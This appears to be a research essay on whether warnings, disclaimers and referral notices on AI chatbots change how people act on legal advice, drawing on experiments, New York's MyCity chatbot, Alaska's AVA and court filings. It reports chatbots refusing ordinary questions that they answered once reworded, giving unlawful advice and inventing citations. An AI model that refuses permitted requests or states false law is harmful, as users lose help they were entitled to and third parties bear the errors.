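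The warned pupils asked Maddox for more hints, 1.09 per problem step against 0.75 (p = .02). They did not make significantly fewer errors or spend significantly more time on each step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have doubted a hint and wanted it clarified, or felt less sure of themselves. A legal chatbot's user who doubts an answer might likewise ask the chatbot itself, "Are you sure?", and a model that is wrong about a deadline can easily repeat the error.

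### A warning that people see every day

Like the Princeton experiment, the LSAT experiment can't show the effect of months of exposure. Participants saw the disclaimer four times, in a session that usually lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may pay less attention to a disclaimer as it repeats (habituation), and compare this to alarm fatigue, which makes people ignore false alarms. They expect disclaimers to work best on new users or in tools that people open only occasionally.

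That expectation is moderately encouraging for legal tools. A court's chatbot that a tenant uses only once, during an eviction, could show her a warning she has never seen. But if she asks the general-purpose chatbot she uses for recipes and emails, she has probably already learned to skip its warning.

The evidence for habituation comes mainly from computer security. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested pop-up warnings for chatbot users, cites findings that people notice and obey security warnings less when they are repeated. Its own participants saw the warnings for only about a week, so it couldn't show whether attention would last. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that varying a warning's appearance slows the decline. Bo and colleagues suggest working the disclaimer into the conversation in different words, or showing it only when errors are particularly likely, but they tested neither.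 Moving or enlarging the notice may not be enough. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of placement among 52 people, but it relied on their own ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them, which averaged 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

### Other tests of general warnings

Two of the three researchers behind the LSAT experiment had already tried a similar disclaimer in a classroom. In early 2024, 199 computer science students in Canada answered a question about databases, then revised their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4 (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*). The tutor handled the question badly, and the average mark fell by 0.10 out of 1, while students became more confident in their answers.

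Students whose tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = .06). They also changed slightly fewer answers, though not significantly, and wrote longer messages to the tutor. The researchers called this a pilot and warned that the effect might wear off. The result points in the same direction as the LSAT result, and the students had real marks at stake, though only bonus ones. But the tutor was mostly unhelpful on this question, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the reminder would also put students off good advice. In their feedback, students asked for a reliable tutor or easier ways to check its answers, such as references to the course material, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be held responsible for any exam mistakes it caused.

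Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three patients, students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. Half of the students also saw the warning displayed prominently. Students switched diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

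The title overstates this result. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of switching in the two groups, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. There was also little reliance to reduce, because the students mostly kept their own diagnosis. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students' trust in ChatGPT was already near its minimum. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, people without a disclaimer followed wrong advice 56% of the time. A person with no legal training is probably closer to the LSAT participants than to a medical student judging a diagnosis. Kıyak and colleagues also made every case deliberately ambiguous, so switching was not clearly a mistake and their experiment could not measure over-reliance.

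Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research in June 2026 and judged that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined. "Mixed" is fair, but only three of the eighteen studies in their table tested a general warning or disclaimer. Two were the LSAT experiment and the medical one. In the third, by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

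Bo and colleagues found that the disclaimer changed people's behaviour on the LSAT questions but did not significantly change how accurate they thought ChatGPT's advice was. Ibrahim and colleagues found the reverse with their sycophancy warnings, which changed people's opinions of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The review also describes the LSAT experiment as direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, which does not fit the disclaimer's results.

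The wording may explain part of the difference between the LSAT and medical results. The medical disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", was about the product in general and left readers to decide what was important. The LSAT disclaimer appeared inside the advice and included a request to verify "this information" and a reason why it might not fit the reader's problem. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and starting levels of trust, so comparing them can't settle whether the wording mattered. A useful next experiment would test both disclaimers on the same kind of people, using legal questions whose answers they could look up.

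### Warnings about particular errors

Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about warnings that describe where an AI system tends to fail. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, a description of typical failures helps users decide where to focus their limited time.

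For the tenant, a targeted warning might read: "Chatbots often get court deadlines wrong. Your deadline depends on how you received the papers. Check it on the court's website." The chatbot would show this only when somebody asked about a deadline, so she would not have learned to ignore it from seeing it under unrelated answers, such as recipes. She would also learn which fact is missing and where to check. None of the studies in the review tested a warning like this on legal questions or compared how carefully people check different kinds of content, so the case for it, though reasonable, comes mostly from other fields.

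Making an answer easier to check may help more than describing its likely faults. In another experiment covered by the review, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues think that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. If a link to the court's page appeared beside "30 days", the tenant could find the error by opening it, provided that it led to the right rule.

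A targeted warning about deadlines still appears whether the deadline given is right or wrong. Factuality indicators instead show how reliable each answer is, using a confidence level or the sources behind it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues found plenty of demand for these indicators. In their survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 77% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about legal matters, nearly as many as for health.

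They then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or to take five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. On average, people rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.78 for the correct ones. The indicators had small effects, and the differences between them disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

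For people who saw a confidence indicator, the researchers labeled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether they were correct. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The indicator changed their judgments about as much as the answer's actual correctness did. An indicator like this would help slightly if a legal chatbot's confidence is well calibrated, but it would make a wrong answer about a deadline more believable if it showed high confidence. Warren and colleagues measured only people's impressions of a screenshot, so the effect on decisions could be smaller still.

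People also interpret confidence differently. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A tenant who read it that way would have less reason to check her "30 days" on the court's website if it came with a high-confidence label.

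## Official chatbots in New York City and Alaska

The experiments on warnings were short, and their participants had little to lose. New York City kept a warning on a live chatbot for more than two years, and for most of that time officials knew the chatbot misstated the law. Alaska's court system found similar faults in its own chatbot before the public could use it, and spent at least a year longer than planned trying to fix them.

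### Unlawful advice on a city website

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and, according to the city's announcement, gave access to "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. Five months later, reporters from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, asked it questions that a landlord or an employer might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (first published in March 2024) describes the results. Quartz quotes the chatbot's answer about rental assistance word for word.

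| Topic | The chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants on rental assistance | "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance" | Since 2008, landlords may not discriminate by lawful source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| Refusing cash | "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free" | A 2020 law requires businesses to accept cash |
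| Workers' tips | An employer can take them | An employer cannot, but can sometimes count them toward the minimum wage |
| Locking out a tenant | Legal | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

The chatbot was also inconsistent. It told one reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, then told ten of the reporter's colleagues that they did not. A user who asked again to check a correct answer could easily have replaced it with a wrong one.

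In all four rows, the wrong answer would mainly hurt someone other than the person using the chatbot. A tenant with a voucher never sees the notice shown to the landlord, and the landlord has little reason to check an answer that permits what they already wanted to do. Even a well-written disclaimer is weak protection here, because it relies on the user to check the answer for someone else's benefit.

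### A stronger notice on the same chatbot

In March 2024 the chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". The page also had a small note that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", and suggested checking answers against the links provided, but the chatbot often provided none.

The city defended the chatbot partly by pointing to these notices. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, said in a statement to Engadget (2024) that the chatbot was clearly marked as a beta product and that its disclaimer encouraged users to double-check its responses and not to substitute them for professional advice. Brown added that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers.

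Within days of the investigation, the city made the notice more prominent. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes the new version, which told users to "always double-check" the information and added "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice". This was an improvement because it gave users something to do and somewhere to check. But by then the city had a list of specific errors, and the notice mentioned none of them. One more sentence could have warned users that the chatbot had been wrong about vouchers, tips and cash.

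The chatbot kept making mistakes, including about the notice. When The Markup asked on 2 April whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot said yes. The next day it wrongly suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, according to Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*. It also said a business could serve customers cheese that a rat had bitten, though it recommended telling them about the rat.

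Adams acknowledged that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he told reporters. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time.

### What happened to the error rate

The new wording on the web page did not change the model, so there was no reason to expect it to reduce errors. The city also seems to have changed the chatbot itself at about the same time. A tenant lawyer had asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot had firmly answered no. The Markup repeated the question word for word and got two very different answers, one of which included a reminder that the chatbot was "not a lawyer". Neither the city nor the reporters published results for a fixed set of questions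 asked before and after the changes, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

The best figures come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors found that it had calculated this rate using the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions users had asked. When calculated using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August. If those rates held for both months, about 160 to 330 questions did not get an accurate answer.

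Some of the failures were refusals. In the office's own analysis, the chatbot did not answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered. When the auditors asked where a restaurant could leave its trash, the chatbot replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but did help after the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. The auditors worried that such failures would most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

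Neither the reporting nor the audit measured whether the notices changed what users did. The Markup noted in its first investigation that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information. For July and August 2025, the audit has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from only 70 people, 50 of them (71%) negative. The technology office preferred to describe negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure of 71% may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to harm, since a restaurant owner wrongly told that he can refuse cash may well press thumbs-up. The audit does not include a count of how many users opened a link after an answer, which would have given at least a rough measure of verification.

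By January 2026 visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He was explaining a $12 billion budget gap, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes the chatbot as his example of the previous administration's waste. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first investigation. The closure is therefore not evidence that the city had measured the harm.

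### Alaska's delayed release

The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built it for the state's courts with a grant from the National Center for State Courts. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that a project meant to take three months had taken well over fifteen. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, usually prefers to release a basic version of new technology and improve it later, but she required AVA to be "100% accurate" because a person who acted on a wrong or incomplete answer could damage an estate or a family.

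Thomson Reuters explains that AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. LawDroid restricted AVA to the court's own probate pages. Each answer links to the pages it relied on, according to the Alaska Court System's user guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. AVA does not read uploaded documents, cover cases other than probate, or tell people what to do in their own case.

If Alaska's chatbot does better than New York's, its narrower subject probably matters more than its use of official sources, since New York's chatbot was supposed to use official pages too. A small team can check answers about one kind of case in one state, but would struggle to check 2,000 pages of business rules.

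Even so, early versions gave information that was not on the court's pages, whichever model the team used. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. A referral is supposed to be the safe part of an answer, but this one would have wasted the time of a user who distrusted AVA and went looking for a lawyer.

Testers also disliked AVA's condolences, so the team removed most of them. Many people who need probate help are grieving, and they told the team they were tired of hearing how sorry everyone was. Lawyers checking the answers for accuracy might not have noticed this problem.

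### Ninety-one questions, then sixteen

The team wrote 91 test questions about probate. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, according to Court Leader (2026), a podcast page for court administrators. LawDroid then adjusted AVA, and the team repeated the process several times. Reviewing 91 answers by hand took too long, so they cut the list to 16, a mix of questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and common ones. Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) include "What if I can't find the will?" and "How do I sell my dad's car if it's not in my name?" None of the 16 is about where to find legal help, the question that produced the imaginary law school.

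A short test can miss frequent errors. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and its errors are independent, it has about a 19% chance of answering all 16 questions correctly (0.9 to the sixteenth power), and less than a one in 10,000 chance of answering all 91 correctly. The real test was harder than this example assumes because the team deliberately included difficult questions. But LawDroid had already adjusted AVA using many of the same questions, which made the test easier and means a good score might not carry over to new ones. Neither NBC News nor Court Leader gives a pass mark or a final score.

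The court released AVA in January 2026, after fixing the errors it could find, and the public can use it on the Alaska Court System website. Marz had wanted AVA to do what the staff at the court's self-help center do, but before the release she lost confidence that it could and lowered her ambitions.

AVA also has disclaimers. Users must first agree to terms, and the court tells them that AVA may make mistakes and that they should check its answers. Checking is easier than it was with New York's chatbot because AVA always links to the relevant page. The review by Blanchard and colleagues found linked sources like these more promising than general warnings.

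### The cost of warning and the cost of waiting

A stronger notice cost New York almost nothing, but users and the tenants, workers and customers they dealt with still bore the consequences of the remaining errors. Alaska spent more than a year of staff time on AVA, and nobody could use it during that period.

Suppose AVA would have answered 500 questions a month with 90% accuracy. A year's delay would then have prevented 600 wrong answers and 5,400 right ones. The right answers were already on the court's website, AVA's only source, so most people lost only convenience. The delay still had drawbacks, because some people would have failed to find the right page and others probably asked a general-purpose chatbot instead. Even so, it seems worthwhile when a mistake could make a family lose its inheritance.

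New York could have reasoned the same way in April 2024. The city already had websites with the information its chatbot was supposed to provide, so business owners would have lost little if it had taken the chatbot down for repairs.

Adams had a point about learning from real users. Within days of the first investigation, members of the public had found errors the reporters had missed. Audits of live chatbots are useful for the same reason. Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, examined a tool for people with family law or probate cases. According to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), they rated its answers in 1,462 user sessions. About 46% were helpful and gave the user a next step, while 1% were wrong or misleading and could harm someone who followed them. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, a test of 16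 questions will miss the problem 85% of the time, and a test of 91 will miss it 40% of the time.

Real users also tell long, muddled stories that court staff find hard to imitate in a test. Porcaro recommends stress testing before release and constant monitoring afterwards. Alaska keeps transcripts of AVA's conversations and may invite an outside organisation to audit them. The need to look for further errors does not excuse leaving known ones uncorrected, and by April 2024 New York City knew about its chatbot's errors on housing vouchers, workers' tips and cash payments.

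### Whether an official seal weakens a disclaimer

People may take a disclaimer less seriously on a government website. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that there is "a different level of trust that's given to government". New York's officials were counting on that trust. At a panel in March 2024, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, said "That can't happen to government", alluding to Air Canada's legal trouble over its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds.

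A government seal probably weakens the warning. The page presents official information alongside a warning not to rely on it, and many users will treat the warning as a formality. A business owner may also assume that the city would not fine anyone for following its own advice. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer can check it against an official source, but an answer on the city's website already seems to come from one. A seal could also strengthen the warning. A court has no obvious reason to disparage its own tool, so people might take its warning more seriously than a company's.

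West was giving an expert opinion, and none of the warning experiments described earlier tested it. An experiment could show people the same wrong answers with or without a court's seal, and with or without a disclaimer, then count how many opened the linked page. This would test whether the disclaimer makes less difference when the seal is present. Detecting that would take roughly four times as many participants as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size. Alaska could run a simpler version on AVA now by varying the notice and counting clicks on the links, without showing anyone a deliberate error.

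## What people with real legal problems do after the warning

The experiments on warnings mostly gave people invented problems, and New York's auditors did not track what users did with the chatbot's answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct*, published by Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues in August 2026, gives a fuller account of people using AI in their own disputes. It analyses posts on Reddit's public discussion forums by people who had used AI on a legal problem. ChatGPT appears in 90.2% of these accounts, so most of the writers had probably seen its notice that it can make mistakes. The researchers had only the posts, so they could not ask the writers whether the notice had made any difference.

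### From 10,289 posts to 153 accounts

Owens and colleagues searched three forums about law and three about AI products for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. Keywords such as "lawyer" and "lawsuit" produced 10,289 candidate posts. A language model picked out those that seemed to describe using AI on a real legal matter, and two of the researchers read these independently, keeping only first-person accounts of the writer's own case. That left 156 posts, or 153 after they merged duplicates. The search also caught posts that only mentioned AI or the law in passing, so the small number doesn't mean that this use of AI is rare.

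The researchers labelled each account on seven points, including the area of law, the opponent, any checking the writer described and the outcome. As a test, two doctoral researchers in law relabelled 30 of the posts. Their agreement (the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose) averaged 0.75 for checking but only 0.36 for the type of risk, so the figures on checking are more dependable than those on risks.

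### How many people reported checking

In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer reported checking the AI's output against another model or an authoritative legal source, or with a professional. Separately, in 30 of the 153 threads (19.6%), the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while their replies could still affect what the writer did.

Fifteen writers (9.8%) compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". These 15 make up more than half of the writers who checked answers independently. Only about 12 others (8% of all writers) reported checking with a legal source or a professional, although some of the 15 may have done that too. Comparing models can expose an error if their answers differ, but models that learned the same outdated rule may agree and make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

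On Reddit, people got more attention in technology forums than in legal forums, but less discussion of their legal problem. Posts in the technology forums drew 38.4 reactions on average, compared with 2.5 in the legal forums. Only 11.3% of the replies in the technology forums discussed the substance of the matter, compared with 65.9% in the legal forums.

Most writers mentioned no check of either kind, but some may have checked without saying so. Someone who posts about getting a deposit back has little reason to add that they looked at a government website first. Owens and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 17.3% as a lower bound on verification. Their conclusion that these users "mostly do not verify" the advice is therefore stronger than their evidence. Even the lower bound assumes that everyone who claimed to have checked did so.

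Reddit users are also unusual because they chose to describe their disputes in public, often in a forum for AI enthusiasts. People may be more willing to share a victory than a mistake, and some posts may be disguised advertising. Anyone who relied on a chatbot and told nobody is missing. JUSTICE avoided this problem by surveying people who had recently had a dispute.

### What happened in their cases

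Owens and colleagues report that accounts of favourable outcomes outnumber accounts of adverse ones by roughly 20 to 1, but their table of outcomes by opponent adds up to 53 favourable and 5 adverse, or about 11 to 1. The other accounts in the table had no clear outcome.

| Opponent | Accounts | Favourable outcome | Adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or institution | 68 | 45.6% | 2.9% |
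| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% | 6.3% |

Neither ratio is a success rate, because the writers judged their own results and decided whether to post them. The posts also leave out harm that people never noticed, such as when a chatbot fails to mention a good defence and the tenant never learns she had one.

Debt, consumer and financial problems were the most common, at 33.3% of accounts, followed by family matters and probate (26.1%) and housing (22.2%). Housing had the highest share of favourable accounts (44.1%). Family matters and probate had the lowest (17.2%) and also the highest share of accounts describing harm (6.9%), although that is only two or three people.

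The differences may partly reflect what people used AI for. In 77.1% of the accounts, people used it to draft something, often a formal letter. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the law. Such a letter can work even if the law in it is wrong, as long as the recipient doesn't check. An opponent's lawyer will probably check, which could help explain the lower success rate against people with lawyers, although people also tend to hire lawyers for harder disputes.

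Twenty accounts involved invented or incorrect law or citations. The writers said three of these ended well and two badly. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant after relying on a court address the AI had made up. Another user, who was facing eviction, found that ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income. In every later session, ChatGPT also urged the user to contact a free law firm, which was sensible but didn't correct the mistake about the grants.

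### When the chatbot declines to answer

The study's most common risk label, applied to 19.6% of accounts, was for a model that refused a request on policy grounds or obstructed it with a safety filter. The share rose from 5.9% in 2023 to 21.9% in 2025 and early 2026. The 2023 figure is one post out of 17, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

Owens and colleagues do not report what these users did next. Some may have found a lawyer or given up, and others may have reworded the question or tried a different chatbot, which takes seconds. New York's auditors got past one of the MyCity chatbot's refusals by repeating the question. The posts probably underrepresent people who stopped at the first refusal, since they would have had less to say about using AI.

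No published experiment appears to have tested how people with real legal problems react when a chatbot declines to help. The closest study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), divided about 600 people into five groups. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw few or many, with or without an explanation. The questions were general, though one was about whether American lawyers can lie for their clients. Explaining the refusals made people's views of them less negative by about a third of a point on the study's scale. The number of refusals made no significant difference.

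*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also found that the way a chatbot handled a request accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what it should do, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. These results support telling the tenant why the tool can't give her a deadline. But both studies measured opinions, so they don't show whether she would then look at the court's website.

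Records of real conversations give more direct evidence of behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges with chatbots on all sorts of topics. They used a language model to classify the user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. They then compared answers that contained a refusal or a disclaimer with answers that didn't, adjusting for factors such as topic and length.

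| Feature of the answer | Checking relative to accepting | Challenging relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 times as high | 2.09 times as high |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 times as high | 1.67 times as high |

In conversations that began with a request for information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.93 times as high after a refusal. Many people evidently argue with a refusal instead of taking it as a prompt to look elsewhere.

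The disclaimer figures are more encouraging than most of the experiments, but they don't show that disclaimers cause people to check. A model may add more caveats to doubtful or disputed answers, which users might question anyway. "Checking" here means asking the same chatbot, much as the warned pupils in Tokyo asked Maddox for more hints. A user who opened a court's website and then continued the conversation without questioning the answer would count as accepting it. A user who left after a refusal would not appear in the comparison, because Biswas and Lin needed a next message to classify.

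### A Czech legal service that warned its users

Frank Bold, a Czech group that includes a law firm and a nonprofit advice centre, gave the public a legal tool with both a disclaimer and a referral notice. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) describes how people used it between May and July 2023. Users registered with their names, typed a question into a form and received an answer from GPT-4, which drew on Frank Bold's guides and articles. They could not ask a follow-up question in the same exchange.

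Before people submitted a question, Frank Bold told them which subjects the tool handled best and that it could not draft documents or look things up online. The answer came with a reminder that the tool was experimental and that users should not trust its answers until someone, ideally an experienced lawyer, had verified them. Frank Bold also added links to relevant articles as a starting point.

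After removing duplicates and irrelevant questions, Kuk and Harasta counted 3,847 queries from 1,252 users. About 35% of the queries asked for advice on what to do, and the rest asked for information about the law. About 30% included facts about the user's situation, sometimes with an amount of personal detail that Kuk called "staggering". Only 129 queries, or 3.4%, gave facts, asked for advice and left the form of the answer open, three features that the researchers associated with consulting a human expert. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the queries and nobody checked the results, so these percentages are rough.

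The notice told people to verify the answers but did not forbid any kind of legal question, so asking for advice did not go against it. Their behavior after reading it is a better test. About 45% of users submitted more than one query, so the reminder did not drive everyone away. The other 55% may have lost confidence in the tool or had only one question. It is impossible to tell which without a comparison group that saw no reminder.

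Kuk and Harasta conclude that warnings may make people more careful but "will not prevent them" from putting legal questions to AI. Their main reason is that personal legal help is too expensive even for the middle class. This persuasively explains why people will keep using chatbots, but warnings could still reduce harm if they led people to check the answers more often. They do not report how many users opened the links or took their answer to a lawyer.

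### AI-written complaints in court

Some chatbot answers end up in court filings. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs had filed in American federal courts, mainly in civil rights and other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how much its sentences varied in length, how often it used words typical of AI and how varied its vocabulary was. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that scored just as high. The remaining increase was 13.9% among complaints that people wrote freely, and 9.8% when the sample included those on standard court forms.

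Other estimates are higher but cover different filings. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial AI detector on random samples of federal complaints, and it flagged 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of the sampled complaints, so the 18% is not specific to self-represented litigants. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California. That figure excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

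All of these figures depend heavily on the detector. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's reply to Shah and Levy, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, calls AI detectors "a limited signal, not a verdict", partly because they disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers. The safest reading is that a substantial minority of self-represented plaintiffs now use AI to help write their complaints.

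Using AI to write a complaint isn't harmful in itself. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints flagged for AI use, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones had more legal citations per page of text. But people with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, and many recent cases are still undecided. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Among those resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the spread of AI and 63% afterwards.

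### Counting invented citations

Invented citations are better evidence of harm, because a judge has usually identified the error. Damien Charlotin's worldwide database of court decisions involving them had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In Canada, an analysis in Law360 Canada found that self-represented litigants had submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 decisions (78.4%) up to March 2026.

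These counts are minimums, since nobody can count a fake citation that the judge and both parties missed. They also leave out much of the cost to the other side, the kind of harm at issue in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*.

The number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. This decline may not be due to the warnings. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and fear of sanctions could have contributed too. Growth in filings pushes the count up, since more filings can produce more fake citations even if each user is just as careful as before. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs filed about 55% more federal cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it.

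The counts can't show how many cases there would have been without warnings, because a fake citation that somebody checked and deleted never gets into the database. Suppose chatbots give litigants 1,000 fake citations, and a disclaimer prompts people to catch 300 of them before filing. The courts receive 700. They would also receive 700 if the chatbots invented only 700 and the disclaimer did nothing.

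Researchers also can't compare litigants who saw a warning with litigants who didn't. Charlotin's database records who used AI, which tool they used where this is known, the type of error and the penalty, but not the notices on the user's screen. The popular chatbots also show much the same notice to everyone. Nor can researchers conclude from the high share of self-represented litigants that they ignore warnings more than lawyers do, because that would require knowing how many people in each group used AI and how many fake citations each group caught.

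### A client with nine claims

Many unsuccessful AI-assisted claims never reach a court, and some contain no invented law. Rania Bouzekrai, a law student at the University of Sussex, describes one in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (2026). A tenant came to the university's housing clinic about a dispute that began in 2022. She clearly and confidently presented nine legal grounds against her landlord, including late protection of her deposit, missing safety certificates, removed furniture and noise. Bouzekrai writes that the influence of AI was "hard to miss".

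The problems were real and the advice was not completely wrong. Some of it was incomplete, some was wrong in small ways that mattered, and some had led her to expect more than she was likely to get under the law. The clinic found only one of the nine claims feasible, the one about the deposit.

A "Check important info" notice would have been of limited use to her. She could have confirmed that the rule on safety certificates existed and still not known whether she had a claim worth bringing four years later. For that she needed someone to apply the law to her whole situation, as a referral notice recommends. She saw the clinic only because an appointment came up at the last minute.

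## Advice to see a lawyer, and whether people can follow it

A referral notice works only if the user can reach an adviser, and the tenant with nine claims almost didn't reach one. The best figures on where chatbot users go for help come from Britain. They are in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, published in September 2026 by the legal charity JUSTICE with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group.

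### Where else chatbot users look for help

The researchers surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About one in six of those with a recent dispute (233 people) had used a chatbot for help with it, and only 6% of these users had relied on it alone. Chatbot users used an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as friends, search engines and government websites, while everyone else used 1.9. Using several sources is not the same as checking the chatbot's answer, since someone can ask a friend about a dispute without mentioning that answer.

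Chatbot users were "somewhat more likely" than others to have used Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, or a legal advice helpline, but less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) mentions the first finding but not the second, which makes chatbots look like a better route to professional help than the survey suggests.

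JUSTICE does not report which source people used first, so its findings don't show that referral notices prompted the visits to Citizens Advice. Some participants had a lawyer before they opened the chatbot. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another used a chatbot to question the work of a solicitor who had checked a building's height on Google Maps.

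People with serious disputes may also seek help from every source they can think of, including chatbots. Suppose that 40% of people with serious disputes and 10% of people with minor ones go to Citizens Advice, whatever a chatbot recommends. If half of chatbot users have serious disputes, but only a quarter of other people do, then 25% of chatbot users and 17.5% of the others will go. Chatbot users seek more help in this example even though the notice has no effect.

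The lower use of solicitors is hard to interpret for the same reason. The gap of 10.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it is probably not due to chance. Some people may have used a chatbot instead of a solicitor, and others may have used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a solicitor. Chatbot users were also younger. Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. A referral notice could even have raised the share of chatbot users who saw a solicitor to 33.9% from something lower.

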